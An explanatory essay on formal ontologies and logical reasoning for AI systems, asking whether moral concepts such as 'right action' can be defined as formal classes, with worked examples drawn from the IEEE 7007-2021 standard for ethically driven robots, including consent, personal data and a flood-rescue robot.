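# Shared ontologies for AI systems and whether moral concepts can be defined as formal classes

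## Ontologies, classes and the moral question

In computing, an ontology is a formal, explicit specification, shared by its users, of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. If programs written by different people attach the same definitions to the same terms, they can exchange records without losing their meaning and will draw the same conclusions from the same facts. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, already listed applications in medicine, mechanical engineering, electronic commerce and law. The engineers' association IEEE (2021) published an ontology for "ethically driven" robots, which raises the question of whether a term such as "right action" can have a fixed formal definition.

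### The philosopher's word and the engineer's

Smith's *Ontology* (2003) dates the word "ontology" to 1613, when the philosophers Rudolf Göckel and Jacob Lorhard coined it independently. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Philosophers in the tradition Smith follows want an exhaustive and correct classification of everything, from particles to people. Because such a classification describes the world, it can be false.

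Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the word "ontology" in the 1980s and gave it a new meaning. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", and later writers mostly quote or amend this definition. A conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relations that somebody assumes to exist in an area of interest. People design these ontologies, and Gruber wanted them judged by their purpose rather than by absolute truth. Gruber (2008), in *Ontology (Definition)*, is more direct, describing an ontology as an artefact for modelling knowledge about some domain, "real or imagined".

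Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, objects that nobody understands "conceptualization" any better than "ontology", so the definition explains nothing. He compares it to telling the subjects of Edward II, who defined an inch as three barley corns, that an inch is the distance light travels in a tiny fraction of a second. He proposes instead that an ontology is a document with a vocabulary, annotations that explain the vocabulary (in ordinary language, examples or pictures), and a logical theory. A competent user needs all of these to work out what the makers meant. The international standard *Information technology — Top-level ontologies (TLO)* (ISO/IEC, 2021) includes much the same components in its definition.

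The gap between the two senses is easy to ignore when the subject is spare parts, but it matters a good deal in ethics. Suppose that a hospital's engineers define RightAction as any action that the ward's protocol permits. This may work perfectly as an engineer's ontology, since every program on the ward uses the term in the same way and no records are misread. But it fails as a philosopher's account of right action, because protocols can be wrong. People arguing over whether moral concepts have formal definitions can't make progress until they say whether they mean definitions that programs can share or correct accounts of the concepts.

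An engineer can also define a term without claiming that anything fits the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* uses unicorns as an example. An engineer who writes that a unicorn exists makes a strong and unwise commitment, while one who writes that any unicorn has a horn commits to very little. So a person who doubts that there are moral facts can still write axioms for moral terms and argue about which axioms to write.

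### A family as an ontology

In a small family, Ann gave birth to Ben and later adopted Carla, and Ben has a daughter, Dora. These four people are individuals, which ISO/IEC calls "particulars". Person is a class, a named kind to which individuals belong. "Has child" is a relation, and if adoption counts, it holds between Ann and Ben, Ann and Carla, and Ben and Dora. An axiom is a formal statement that limits the possible interpretations of the classes and relations, for example that nobody is their own child. With that axiom, a record that lists Ben as his own child contradicts the ontology, and a program can flag it.

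A class has a full definition when its designer has written down conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for belonging to it. Grandparent is an easy case:

Grandparent(x) ↔ Person(x) ∧ ∃y ∃z (hasChild(x, y) ∧ hasChild(y, z))

In words, x is a grandparent if and only if x is a person who has a child who has a child. Reading this from left to right gives the necessary conditions, so anyone without a grandchild is not a grandparent, while reading it from right to left gives the sufficient conditions, so any person with a grandchild is one. A reasoner, which is a program that derives what follows logically from axioms and recorded facts, will therefore put Ann in the class without anyone having to enter her as a grandparent.

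A class without a full definition is a primitive class, however many axioms constrain it. Person is an example. The designer may write that every person is a living thing and that no person is a building. These axioms rule some things out, but they do not add up to a test for being a person, so somebody has to record that Ann is one. ISO/IEC use "primitive" more narrowly, for terms so basic that any definition of them would be circular or a mere paraphrase. Some primitive classes fit that narrower sense, but others are primitive only because the designer chose not to define them fully.

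Gruber prefers full definitions (he calls them "complete") wherever a designer can give them, but one of his own examples shows why a designer might leave a term only partly defined. He wanted to define a physical quantity, such as 3 metres, for programs that exchange engineering models. His first attempt fully defined a quantity as whatever has a magnitude, in one particular computer format for numbers, and a unit from a list of seven. This was clear and consistent, but he rejected it because the number format was a detail of the machines and the list excluded every other unit, and what engineers mean by a quantity depends on neither. His second attempt defined a physical quantity as anything with a magnitude and a unit of measure. That is still a full definition, but Magnitude now has only a sufficient condition (all real numbers are magnitudes), because Gruber wanted to leave room for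 vectors and tensors.

A full definition can be precise and still be wrong, and it determines what belongs to a class only as clearly as the classes it mentions are themselves defined. Defining a wrongful action as one that causes undue harm has the form of a full definition, but the hard part is still to define "undue" and "harm".

### Why common words are not enough

Suppose Ann's family is recorded in two databases, one at Carla's school and one at a genetics clinic. Both databases define the class Parent fully, and in the same symbols, as a person who has a child. School staff record "has child" when somebody is legally responsible for a pupil, while clinic staff record it when one person has inherited genes from another. If Ann has a hereditary heart condition and somebody merges the databases, the clinic's program will list Carla among the people at risk, even if she inherited no genes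 from Ann.

In what Smith calls the Tower of Babel problem, different groups use one label for several meanings, or several labels for one, and combining their data gets steeply harder as more groups join. The people responsible often don't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a 1990 study by Newton in which people tapped the rhythm of a tune for listeners to recognise. Listeners found this hard, and the tappers found it hard to realise how little they had conveyed. Similarly, a designer who already knows what "has child" means can find it hard to see how little the label tells other people.

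A reasoner will not catch the mistake either. Neuhaus gives the example of an axiom stating that nothing is both a dog and a German shepherd. The axiom is false but logically consistent, because the two names are arbitrary symbols in the logic, like P and R. Only a reader who knows the words or has the annotations can tell that the axiom is wrong.

Guarino gives the problem a mathematical form. Let D be the set of individuals under discussion and W the set of possible states of affairs, or possible worlds. An ordinary two-place relation is just a set of pairs: who has which child, as things stand. The meaning of the relation is something more. Guarino represents it as a function that assigns such a set to every world:

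ρ: W → 2^(D×D)

In the actual world, the school's function yields the pairs Ann–Ben, Ann–Carla and Ben–Dora, while the clinic's yields only Ann–Ben and Ben–Dora. In a world where Ann never adopted anyone, the two functions yield the same pairs, so comparing the records would not reveal that the school and the clinic mean different things. Guarino defines a conceptualization as a domain, its possible worlds and a collection of these functions. Axioms can only approximate it, because they usually allow interpretations that the designer didn't intend. He therefore warns that two systems with the same vocabulary may not agree unless they commit to the same conceptualization. Even an overlap between two sets of axioms is little proof of agreement, because the interpretations they share may be ones that neither designer intended.

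The designers can easily fix the family's case by replacing "has child" with two relations, "has legal child" and "has genetic child", explaining each in a plain sentence, and adding axioms that distinguish them. The school can share these definitions without learning any genetics. On Gruber's account, a system commits to an ontology when its observable behaviour is consistent with the definitions. It need not contain the same facts as the other systems that share the ontology, or be able to answer every question that can be expressed in the shared vocabulary.

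### Three levels

Designers commonly divide the work among ontologies at three levels, as Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023) describe in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*. A top-level ontology contains categories that nearly every subject needs, such as object, event and process. A core ontology contains the terms of a broad field, which for families would include Person, "has legal child" and perhaps Guardian. An application ontology adds what one system requires, such as the school's class EmergencyContact. Guarino, who puts "domain" and "task" ontologies at the middle level, observes that application terms often stand for roles that things play in some activity, as EmergencyContact stands for a role that a person plays.

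The borders between kinds of ontology are partly a matter of convenience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the one between top-level and domain ontologies as arbitrary. The first builders of top-level ontologies also found agreement harder to reach than they had hoped, and Smith reported in 2003 that they had largely given up on a single one for everybody. The 2021 ISO/IEC standard sets requirements that any top-level ontology must meet.

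Moral disagreement causes problems at the lower levels of an ontology rather than at the top, because people with opposed moral views can mean the same thing by top-level terms such as "event" or "process". Smith argues that to build a common ontology of world history, people would have to fit all legal and political systems, rights and beliefs into one clear list of categories. He thinks the obstacles are prodigious. The IEEE ontology for robots is at the core level, where this difficulty arises.

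### What is different about right action

Houghtaling and colleagues mention an elderly person who refuses to take medicine at the prescribed time. A care robot might accept the refusal on the principle of autonomy. Two nurses who watched this might agree about the drug, the risk of missing a dose, what the patient said and how clear her mind was. One might still think that the robot did right, and the other that it should have pressed her or called a doctor. Many moral disagreements end when more facts come in, and this one might end if the nurses learned that the patient had misheard the question. But they could also know everything about the case and still disagree over whether the robot acted rightly.

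The two nurses could each write a full definition of a right act of care. One would call an act right if and only if it respects the patient's informed wishes, and the other if and only if it best protects her health. A reasoner with the relevant facts could apply either definition. The robot's act would belong to the class under only one of them, and nothing in the logic favours either definition.

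The school and the clinic solved a similar problem by splitting one term into two. The nurses can do the same, with one class for acts that respect her wishes and another for acts that protect her health, and this will remove the confusion from their records. But the robot still has to either leave the pill or urge her to take it, and the nurses still disagree about which it should do.

In accounting, as in ethics, people can agree on the facts but classify them differently. Smith cites Guarino's example of American and international accounting standards, which often put the same cost items into different categories. As of 2003, nobody had found an algorithm to convert statements from one system to the other, because so much depended on changing case law and accountants' judgement. Accountants tolerate this partly because somebody has the power to decide which standard a company must follow.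 No authority that everyone accepts has that power over right and wrong.

People who ask whether ethics can go into an ontology tend to run three questions together.

Sharing a moral vocabulary requires much less of AI systems than agreeing on what is right. Gruber advises ontology designers to make as few claims about the world as the exchange of knowledge requires, which leaves the parties free to add their own. Two care robots could use "norm", "refusal" and "violation" in the same sense while following different norms. Houghtaling and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for the IEEE standard, describing it as a consensus on concepts and terminology that prescribes no ethical theory.

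The fact that programs can share moral terms doesn't show whether those terms have full definitions, since programs routinely share primitive classes like Person, which have none. Rightness might follow a finite pattern that nobody has yet written down, or any finite set of conditions might fail to cover some new case. "Right" might also be a contested concept, whose proper use people keep disputing with good reasons on each side. The answer may vary by term, and a particular legal right may have a full definition even if fairness has none.

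The remaining question is who has the authority to choose a definition. If two full definitions are both consistent, logic can't determine which to use, so a committee, a hospital, a legislature or the patient herself has to choose. Even if no moral term has a full definition, somebody still has to decide which axioms go into the ontology and how to word the annotations. An engineering committee may well have authority over how robot makers use the word "right". That doesn't establish that it has any authority over what a robot should do at a bedside, and neither does its members' skill in logic.

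## How a program draws conclusions from shared definitions

A reasoner takes an ontology's axioms and the recorded facts as premises and applies the same fixed rules to them, whoever chose the axioms. One rule lets it conclude B from A and "if A then B". Another lets it apply a statement about all individuals to any particular one. These rules belong to classical first-order logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out in full. Its sentences combine names for individuals and symbols for classes and relations with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→), "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃).

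Houghtaling and colleagues explain that the IEEE ontology for robots defines personal data as an information artifact about a person. Information artifacts are things that carry information, such as books and digital files.

### Four kinds of axiom

A subclass axiom places one class inside another. In the IEEE ontology, health data is a subcategory of personal data:

∀x (HealthData(x) → PersonalData(x))

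This axiom means that all health data is personal data. The reverse does not follow, so a reasoner given John's bank statement as personal data will not conclude that it is health data. Subclass axioms also form chains. All personal data is an information artifact, so if staff enter a blood test result as health data, the reasoner will conclude that it is an information artifact too, although nobody entered it as one.

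A full definition, like that of Grandparent, works in both directions:

∀x (PersonalData(x) ↔ InformationArtifact(x) ∧ ∃y (Person(y) ∧ isAbout(x, y)))

Under this definition, something is personal data if and only if it is an information artifact about a person. A reasoner given only the entry "this file is personal data" can therefore infer that the file is about a person, even if the entry doesn't identify that person.

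A disjointness axiom keeps two classes apart:

∀x ¬(Person(x) ∧ InformationArtifact(x))

The axiom means that nothing is both a person and an information artifact. Even something this obvious has to be stated, because a reasoner has no background knowledge about people and files. Without the axiom, it couldn't rule out that John is a file.

The domain and range of a relation are the classes to which the things on its left and right sides belong. The designers might add these two axioms, where a controller is an organisation that administers access to personal data:

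∀x ∀y (isAbout(x, y) → InformationArtifact(x))

∀x ∀y (hasController(x, y) → Controller(y))

The domain of "is about" is the class of information artifacts, so anything that is about something is an information artifact. The range of "has controller" is the class of controllers, so if one thing has another as its controller, the second is a controller. Houghtaling and colleagues specify relations this way in their worked example of a robot that helps during floods.

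### Classifying John's file

A hospital clerk records that file f is about John and that John is a person. The reasoner can now proceed as follows:

1. isAbout(f, John). The clerk recorded this.
2. Person(John). The clerk recorded this too.
3. InformationArtifact(f). The domain axiom holds for every x and y, so it holds for f and John: if f is about John, then f is an information artifact. Line 1 supplies the "if" part.
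4. Person(John) ∧ isAbout(f, John). This joins lines 2 and 1.
5. ∃y (Person(y) ∧ isAbout(f, y)). John is a person whom f is about, so there is such a person.
6. PersonalData(f). Lines 3 and 5 together meet the conditions in the definition.

The derivation needs the domain axiom. Without it, the clerk would also have to record that f is an information artifact, because being about a person satisfies only half of the definition.

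If a care robot built by another company has the same axioms and the same two facts, its software can't consistently deny that f is personal data, because that conclusion follows from them. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every interpretation in which all the premises are true. An interpretation is a choice of which individuals are under discussion and what the names and symbols stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the rules of first-order logic are sound, meaning that only conclusions that follow can be derived with them, and complete, meaning that every conclusion that follows can be. The hospital's program and the robot may search for derivations in different ways, but the same conclusions follow from their shared premises.

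Two programs need the same facts as well as the same axioms to reach the same conclusions. If a robot has no information about whom a file concerns, it can't classify the file. A program may also never reach a conclusion that follows from its facts and axioms, because it runs out of time or its makers left out some of the inference rules.

### How a robot becomes a person

Domain axioms can produce results that surprise the people who wrote them. In the IEEE ontology, "consents to" has three places, as when John consents to share his medical record with Hospital X. A designer who believes that only persons can consent might write:

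∀x ∀y ∀z (consentsTo(x, y, z) → Person(x))

A care robot, r, then forwards John's file to the hospital, and its software mistakenly records consentsTo(r, f, HospitalX). The reasoner treats both the entry and the axiom as true, so it concludes that the robot is a person, whereas many databases would reject an entry of the wrong type with an error message. The robot's maintenance log is an information artifact about r, so it now counts as personal data, and any privacy rules the hospital has attached to that class will apply to it.

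The designer can prevent this by making the two classes disjoint:

∀x (Robot(x) → ¬Person(x))

If somebody has also recorded that r is a robot, and the ontology states that no robot is a person, the reasoner will derive both that r is a person and that r is not. It can report the contradiction, but it can't determine which premise is wrong. The entry about consent might be wrong, r might be a human nurse listed under a robot's number, or perhaps the designer should not have restricted consent to persons. Somebody also had to choose the axiom that no robot is a person. It is sensible for a hospital's records, but the logic also allows the opposite axiom.

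Something similar happens when engineers write a requirement as though it were a description. A hospital might want never to hold a file about a person without that person's consent, and its engineers might write:

∀x ∀y ∀z (Person(x) ∧ isAbout(y, x) ∧ holds(z, y) → consentsTo(x, y, z))

If staff then enter John's file but forget to ask for his consent, the reasoner will infer that he consented rather than report that his consent is missing. A requirement that people can break must be represented differently, and the IEEE ontology has separate classes for norms and for violations of them.

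Consent also fits badly with the way first-order logic treats identity. If a and b are the same thing, whatever is true of a is true of b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fails for some ordinary sentences. If Harry and Donald are one man with two names, Dick may know that Harry is wicked without knowing that Donald is. "Consents to" looks like another such case. Suppose John consents to share his medical record with Hospital X, which is the same company as a data broker he has never heard of. The reasoner will conclude that he consents to share the record with the data broker. Lawyers could dispute that conclusion, but a designer who represents consent as a plain three-place relation has already accepted it, perhaps without noticing.

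### When nobody has recorded an answer

If nobody has recorded whether John consented, a program's conclusion depends on how it treats missing information. Many database systems make the closed-world assumption, under which a statement is false if the records neither contain nor imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a travel agent who searches a database for direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none, and tells the client that there are none, relying on the database being complete. Reasoners for the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a widely used language for writing ontologies, make the open-world assumption, under which a statement is unknown if it is neither recorded nor implied by the records. Such a reasoner could derive neither that John consented nor that he did not.

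Neither assumption is always safer. A program that treats anything missing from John's record as false will protect his privacy if his consent is missing, but it might kill him if he has an allergy that nobody recorded.

The open-world assumption makes definitions that contain "not" harder to satisfy. A hospital's ontology might fully define an unapproved file as personal data that nobody has consented to share. Finding no recorded consent for a file doesn't put it in this class, because there may be a consent that nobody has entered. Somebody has to state that there is none, or that the hospital's list of consents is complete. Similarly, if a harmless action is defined as one that harms nobody, the reasoner can't classify an action as harmless from a list of people it didn't harm, however long, until somebody states that the list includes everyone.

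### Adding information

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding information never withdraws a conclusion. If Γ and Δ are sets of premises and φ is a conclusion, then

if Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ⊆ Δ, then Δ ⊢ φ

where "⊢" means that a derivation leads from the premises on its left to the conclusion on its right, and "⊆" that every member of Γ is also in Δ. The reason is simple: a derivation uses certain premises, and adding others does not remove them. The classification of f used two facts and two axioms. Any system that contains those four premises will support the same conclusion, even if it has thousands of other axioms. Companies can therefore extend a shared ontology with terms of their own without losing any of the conclusions that they already share.

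Monotonicity makes mistakes harder to correct. If staff learn that f is about another man called John, they might add a statement that f is not about this John. But the old record remains, so the reasoner will still classify f as personal data, and the premises now contradict each other. To correct the mistake, staff have to delete the old record.

Much ordinary reasoning is not monotonic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but they withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Closed-world reasoning is also non-monotonic, since the travel agent has to withdraw the answer "there are none" once somebody enters a flight. Rules with exceptions, which are common in ethics, need either a non-monotonic logic or axioms that spell out every exception.

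### What a contradiction does

One contradiction can ruin a whole set of records, because in classical logic every statement follows from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered a short argument for this in the twelfth century. Applied to the robot, it goes like this:

1. r is a person. This follows from the record that r consented.
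2. r is not a person. This follows from r's being a robot.
3. Either r is a person or John is dead. An "or" statement is true if either part is true, and line 1 gives the first part.
4. John is dead. Line 2 rules out the first part of line 3, which leaves only the second.

The same argument works for any statement put in place of "John is dead", such as "John is alive" or "John consented to everything". A set of premises is consistent exactly when at least one statement does not follow from it. Two systems that share contradictory premises can therefore derive all the same conclusions, but only because each can derive every statement, including both "John is dead" and "John is not dead".

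Not all logicians accept this. Some object that the conclusion may be irrelevant to the premises. If someone's premises imply both that a hot dog is a sandwich and that it isn't, they have made a mistake somewhere, but they have learned nothing about the economy. In the late fifteenth century, members of the Cologne School rejected the step from line 3 to line 4. A logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement is now called paraconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from physics. Bohr's theory of the atom held that an orbiting electron radiated no energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which implied that it must. Physicists did not infer arbitrary claims about electrons from this contradiction.

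The practical case for such logics is that computers often hold inconsistent information, because someone entered it wrongly or it came from several sources. No algorithm can always tell whether a set of first-order premises is consistent, so a contradiction may stay hidden and produce false answers to unrelated questions.

Another approach keeps the classical rules but applies them only to consistent selections of the records. Suppose a hospital reports that John is diabetic and consented, a clinic reports that he is diabetic and did not consent, and a third record gives Mary's age as 40. The hospital's and clinic's reports contradict each other, so the largest consistent selections each contain one of them and Mary's record. Both selections imply that John is diabetic and that Mary is 40, so a program can accept these conclusions and refer the question of consent to a person. A stricter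 program would use only records that appear in every selection, so it would accept Mary's age but not John's diabetes. Either program gives up monotonicity, since a new record giving Mary a different age would make it withdraw the conclusion that she is 40.

OWL reasoners usually just report that the ontology is inconsistent, though many can also help an engineer find a small set of axioms and facts that clash. They can also warn of a problem before there is a contradiction. If a designer defines a consenting robot as a robot that consents to something, a reasoner can warn that the axioms imply there are no consenting robots. A class may be empty, but recording a consenting robot would create a contradiction, so the warning lets an engineer look for the mistake before anybody does that.

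### First-order logic and OWL DL

The IEEE standard's axioms are in the Common Logic Interchange Format, a notation for first-order logic. Houghtaling and colleagues expect many developers to be more familiar with OWL, so they also describe a mapping of the axioms into OWL DL, a restricted form of OWL based on description logics. They call this mapping approximate because OWL DL is less expressive. It has equivalents for the ontology's concepts and relations, but not for all of its axioms.

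Engineers accept the restriction because it guarantees an answer. In first-order logic, a program can be designed to find a derivation of any conclusion that follows, given enough time. But if a conclusion does not follow, the program may search forever, and its users have no general method for deciding whether to keep waiting. OWL DL leaves out enough of first-order logic to make it decidable whether a conclusion follows, so a correct reasoner will always finish with a yes or a no, although it may take too long to be useful to a robot at a bedside.

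The definition of personal data survives the translation. One OWL notation, which Houghtaling and colleagues also use, is close to English:

PersonalData EquivalentTo: InformationArtifact and (isAbout some Person)

OWL DL can also express the subclass, disjointness, domain and range axioms for classes and two-place relations, so a reasoner can classify f as before.

Consent is harder, because each relation in OWL DL links only two things. An engineer might try to replace the three-place relation with pairs, recording which people have consented about which files, which people have consented to share with which organisations, and which organisations may receive which files. But pairs lose information. Imagine three consents:

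- John consents to share his medical record with Hospital X.
- John consents to share a report on his family's genes with Clinic Y.
- His sister Mary consents to share the family report with Hospital X.

The pairs will link John to the family report, John to Hospital X, and the family report to Hospital X. The engineer would record the same pairs if John had agreed to let Hospital X have the family report, but he never agreed to that.

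The usual solution is to treat each consent as an individual in its own right. John's consent to share his file f with Hospital X becomes an individual c, which belongs to the class Consent and has three links:

givenBy(c, John)

covers(c, f)

givenTo(c, HospitalX)

Mary's consent is a different individual with its own links, so the combinations of giver, file and recipient stay intact. The engineer also has to add axioms that give every consent exactly one giver, one file and one recipient, which the form of the three-place relation guaranteed. "Only persons can consent" becomes an axiom about the range of "given by", and if someone carelessly enters a robot as the giver, the program will still conclude that the robot is a person. The new arrangement also allows a consent to have properties of its own, such as a date.

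Some axioms, including the hospital's badly written requirement, have no exact equivalent even after this change. That requirement implies that for every person, file and organisation it links, some consent connects the same three. OWL DL can express a weaker axiom, that each file an organisation holds is covered by some consent, but Mary's consent would satisfy that axiom for a file about John.

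Developers can therefore say that two systems follow the same standard even though the systems differ in what they can derive. For example, a hospital's program might use the first-order axioms while a robot uses an OWL version that omits or weakens some of them. Once somebody has translated the terms, the hospital's axioms support everything that the robot can derive from the same facts, but the robot will have to leave open some questions that the hospital's program can answer.

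### Agreement and truth

Soundness guarantees true conclusions only if the premises are true, and a derivation can't show that they are. The classification of f also doesn't depend on what files and people are. "Information artifact" could instead mean "city", "person" could mean "river" and "is about" could mean "stands on", with f as London and John as the Thames. If we consider only cities and rivers, the domain axiom is still true, since only cities stand on anything. "Personal data" now means a city that stands on a river, and the same six lines prove that London is one.

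If the hospital's program and the robot both classify f as personal data, this is some evidence that their makers implemented the rules correctly, but not that the definition is a good one. Under the IEEE definition, any digital file that encodes information about someone is personal data. Houghtaling and colleagues warn that applications must allow for different interpretations of the vocabulary in different jurisdictions. In a country whose privacy law protects only the living, a scanned biography of Napoleon would not be personal data in the legal sense, but every system that uses the IEEE definition and has a record that Napoleon was a person would still have to classify it as personal data.

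Hospital engineers might define RightAction as whatever the ward's protocol permits. If the protocol permits staff to hide drugs in a patient's food, every robot that shares this definition will conclude that hiding them is right. A patient who objects can agree that the conclusion follows from the definition and still reject the definition.

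## The IEEE ontology standard for ethically driven robots

In 2016 IEEE began an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which led to a series of standards projects. For one of them, a working group led by the roboticist Edson Prestes spent four years on IEEE 7007-2021, which IEEE published in November 2021. In *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021) write that the group wanted engineers and ethicists to be able to design robots together, and experts from different fields to communicate precisely. The standard extends a 2015 IEEE standard that covers general concepts in robotics.

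The axioms are the authoritative part of the standard. The group added plain-English explanations, diagrams and four use cases to help readers, so the standard has all the components Neuhaus expects of an ontology.

### The top level and the four subdomains

The top-level ontology divides everything into physical entities, which exist in space and time, and abstract entities. Physical entities include agents, information artifacts, processes, events (which are parts of processes), and situations. A situation is a part of reality that some agent can perceive, made up of things and the relations between them, such as a flooded street with two people on a roof. Plans, methods and other descriptions are abstract. The group included only the terms that the rest of the standard needs, and Prestes and colleagues do not intend this top level for use elsewhere.

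Four ontologies below it cover particular subdomains. In the one on norms and ethical principles, a norm describes how agents should or should not act, and an ethical theory prescribes norms. An agent can "subscribe to" a theory, which then limits the agent's available plans. The ontology also has a class for roles, which carry rights and obligations. An agent in the role of caregiver, for example, is responsible for protecting the person in its care. Another class, Action Rationale, contains the justifications for actions, such as respect for a patient's autonomy.

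The data privacy ontology defines personal data and the "consents to" relation. It also links each data transfer to a policy, and each policy to a principle it implements, such as privacy by design. For example, when John emails his medical record to Hospital X, the email is a transaction within the hospital's admission process, and the hospital's access policy governs that process.

In the ontology of transparency and accountability, an explanation is a reply to a request. Houghtaling and colleagues imagine a head nurse who asks a delivery robot why a patient's medicine was late. The robot selects a plan for explaining, which determines what it tells her and how. It may use data about itself and its work, such as a log showing that another nurse cancelled the order, or data about the outside world, such as the medicine being out of stock. It can also state where the information came from,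 so she can judge how far to trust it. A robot's designer can give explanations in the same format, for example to a regulator.

The fourth ontology, on managing ethical violations, covers what happens when an agent breaks a norm.

### From a situation to a finding of responsibility

The four ontologies share enough terms to describe an incident from beginning to end. Houghtaling and colleagues use the example of a care robot that fails to dispense medicine on time. With a few details added, it goes like this:

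1. The robot perceives a situation: it is nine o'clock, and a patient's tablet is due.
2. It selects a plan for that situation. Its makers have limited it to plans that a theory of medical duty prescribes.
3. It begins the actions that implement the plan, which are to fetch the tablet and hand it over.
4. These actions ought to satisfy the norm of non-maleficence, which forbids harming patients. But the robot jams, and the patient gets the tablet at noon.
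5. A monitor detects a norm violation and records it. The monitor can be a part of the robot, another robot or a person, and here it is a human operator.
6. Somebody with the authority to do so ascribes responsibility for the violation, and has to justify the decision. The grounds may include the causes of the violation, the obligations of those involved, and what they knew and were able to do. If a wrongly assembled part caused the jam, the company that designed the robot may be responsible. If the norm was a legal one, the decision may also carry a sanction.

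Because each of these steps has its own class, an auditor's program could trace a sanction back to the situation in which the robot chose its plan. Houghtaling and colleagues list questions that such a system should be able to answer, including which norms a plan must satisfy, which data went into an explanation, and who is responsible for a violation.

The answers depend on judgements that people have to make. Between the fourth and fifth steps, somebody has decided that bringing this tablet three hours late counts as harm. The ontology can represent the norm against harm, but it doesn't define harm in a way that would let a reasoner make that decision from the times alone.

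Houghtaling and colleagues say the norms ontology is meant to represent an agent that follows, or fails to follow, some ethical theory, not to describe what ethical behaviour is in a given context. They apply it even to a simple industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement nearby. This robot can be said to select its plans under a duty-based ethics that its programmers built in, although it has no concept of duty.

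An ethical violation is therefore relative to the theory that governs the agent's plans. If a company gave its robots a theory that prescribed neglecting elderly patients, neglecting them would satisfy the robots' ethical norms and stopping to help would violate those norms. The neglect might be illegal, but nothing in the ontology of norms makes the theory a bad one.

Users of IEEE's *Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems* (2021) choose the ethical theory themselves and have to find the ethical criteria that apply to their designs. Conforming to the standard does not amount to complying with any law. The standard mostly provides a vocabulary for writing down ethical principles, although its title and a survey's description of the project could lead developers to expect the principles themselves. The survey, *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025),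 describes the project as exploring the ethical principles that should guide the development of robots.

### Advising a rescue team in a flood

To show how an application can use this vocabulary, Houghtaling and colleagues adapt a scenario from earlier research on software agents that reason about norms. A robot assists human teams during floods by recommending what they should do. Its recommendations have to respect two norms:

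- It is obligatory to deploy emergency services to an area at high risk of flooding.
- It is forbidden to evacuate people into an unsafe area.

The records describe an area called Wobegon as high-risk, so the obligation applies and the robot should recommend sending emergency services there. Suppose that the team is also considering an evacuation, e, from Wobegon to a second area, Hilltop. Houghtaling and colleagues write the two norms in a language that adds "if … then" rules to OWL. With simpler names, their rule for the prohibition is:

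Area(a) ∧ hasProperty(a, unsafe) ∧ AgentAction(e) ∧ hasDestination(e, a) ∧ ProhibitionNorm(n) ∧ constrains(n, e) → hasState(n, activated) ∧ hasState(e, disabled)

In words, if an evacuation's destination has the property "unsafe" and a prohibition constrains that evacuation, the prohibition is activated and the evacuation is disabled. If a gas main breaks at Hilltop and somebody records the area as unsafe, the reasoner derives that evacuation e is disabled.

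The reasoner only labels actions as disabled, so engineers also have to write planning software that leaves those actions out of its recommendations. The team's commander can still order the evacuation. If the commander does, the records remain consistent, because the rule implies only that the evacuation is disabled, not that it never happens. Unlike the hospital's badly written consent requirement, this rule lets the team record that the evacuation took place, that a norm forbade it and that the commander violated the norm.

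The rule also depends on how people record places. In the example, Wobegon lies within a larger area, area1. If officials record only that area1 is unsafe, the rule will not disable an evacuation to a village inside it, because a reasoner cannot infer from that record that the village is unsafe. The engineers can add an axiom that every part of an unsafe area is unsafe, but it will sometimes be wrong, since a flooded district may contain a dry hill.

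### If nobody has inspected the destination

Suppose instead that nobody has been to Hilltop, and the records contain nothing about whether it is safe. The rule does not apply, so the reasoner does not derive that the evacuation is disabled. Under the open-world assumption, it does not conclude that Hilltop is safe either. But the robot has to recommend something. If engineers wrote its planning software to permit every action that has no "disabled" label, the robot may send people to a place that nobody has checked.

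The English norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, whether or not anybody knows it is unsafe, but the formal rule covers only areas whose danger is recorded or follows from the records. During a flood, there may be many areas that nobody has had time to inspect.

The engineers could reverse the default, so that the robot recommends an evacuation only if somebody has recorded the destination as safe. This would stop the robot from sending people to an unchecked area with a broken gas main, but people in Wobegon might drown while waiting for an inspector. The better default depends partly on facts, such as how fast the water is rising and how often unchecked areas turn out to be dangerous. It also depends on whether leading people into danger is worse than leaving them in it, and people who agree on the probabilities can disagree about that.

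In a third design, the robot would tell the commander that Hilltop is uninspected and leave the decision to them. The rule can't do this by itself, because it can't test for a missing record. Either the planning software has to check for one, or somebody has to enter "not yet inspected" as a fact.

Even labeling a bridge "unsafe" in the records takes several steps. A camera gives the robot an image of the bridge, a trained model may estimate a 30% chance that it will collapse, and somebody has to decide whether 30% is enough to call it unsafe. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), a paper on robot arms, reports that the field still lacks unified systems that combine learned perception with interpretable symbolic rules to control ethical decisions in real time.

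### If the danger passes

At noon a crew repairs the gas main, and an inspector records Hilltop as safe. If the old record listing Hilltop as unsafe is still there, the rule still applies and the evacuation remains disabled, because the logic is monotonic. If the engineers have also stated that nothing is both safe and unsafe, the two records contradict each other.

Deleting the old record removes the reason for disabling the evacuation, but the "disabled" label may remain, depending on the software. A program that recomputes its conclusions after each change will drop the label at once. Some programs instead save their conclusions among the recorded facts, and these would keep the label unless they also tracked which records each conclusion came from. If the label remains, the robot will still refuse to recommend the evacuation even though the area is marked as safe, and the rescuers will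 find nothing in the current records to explain why.

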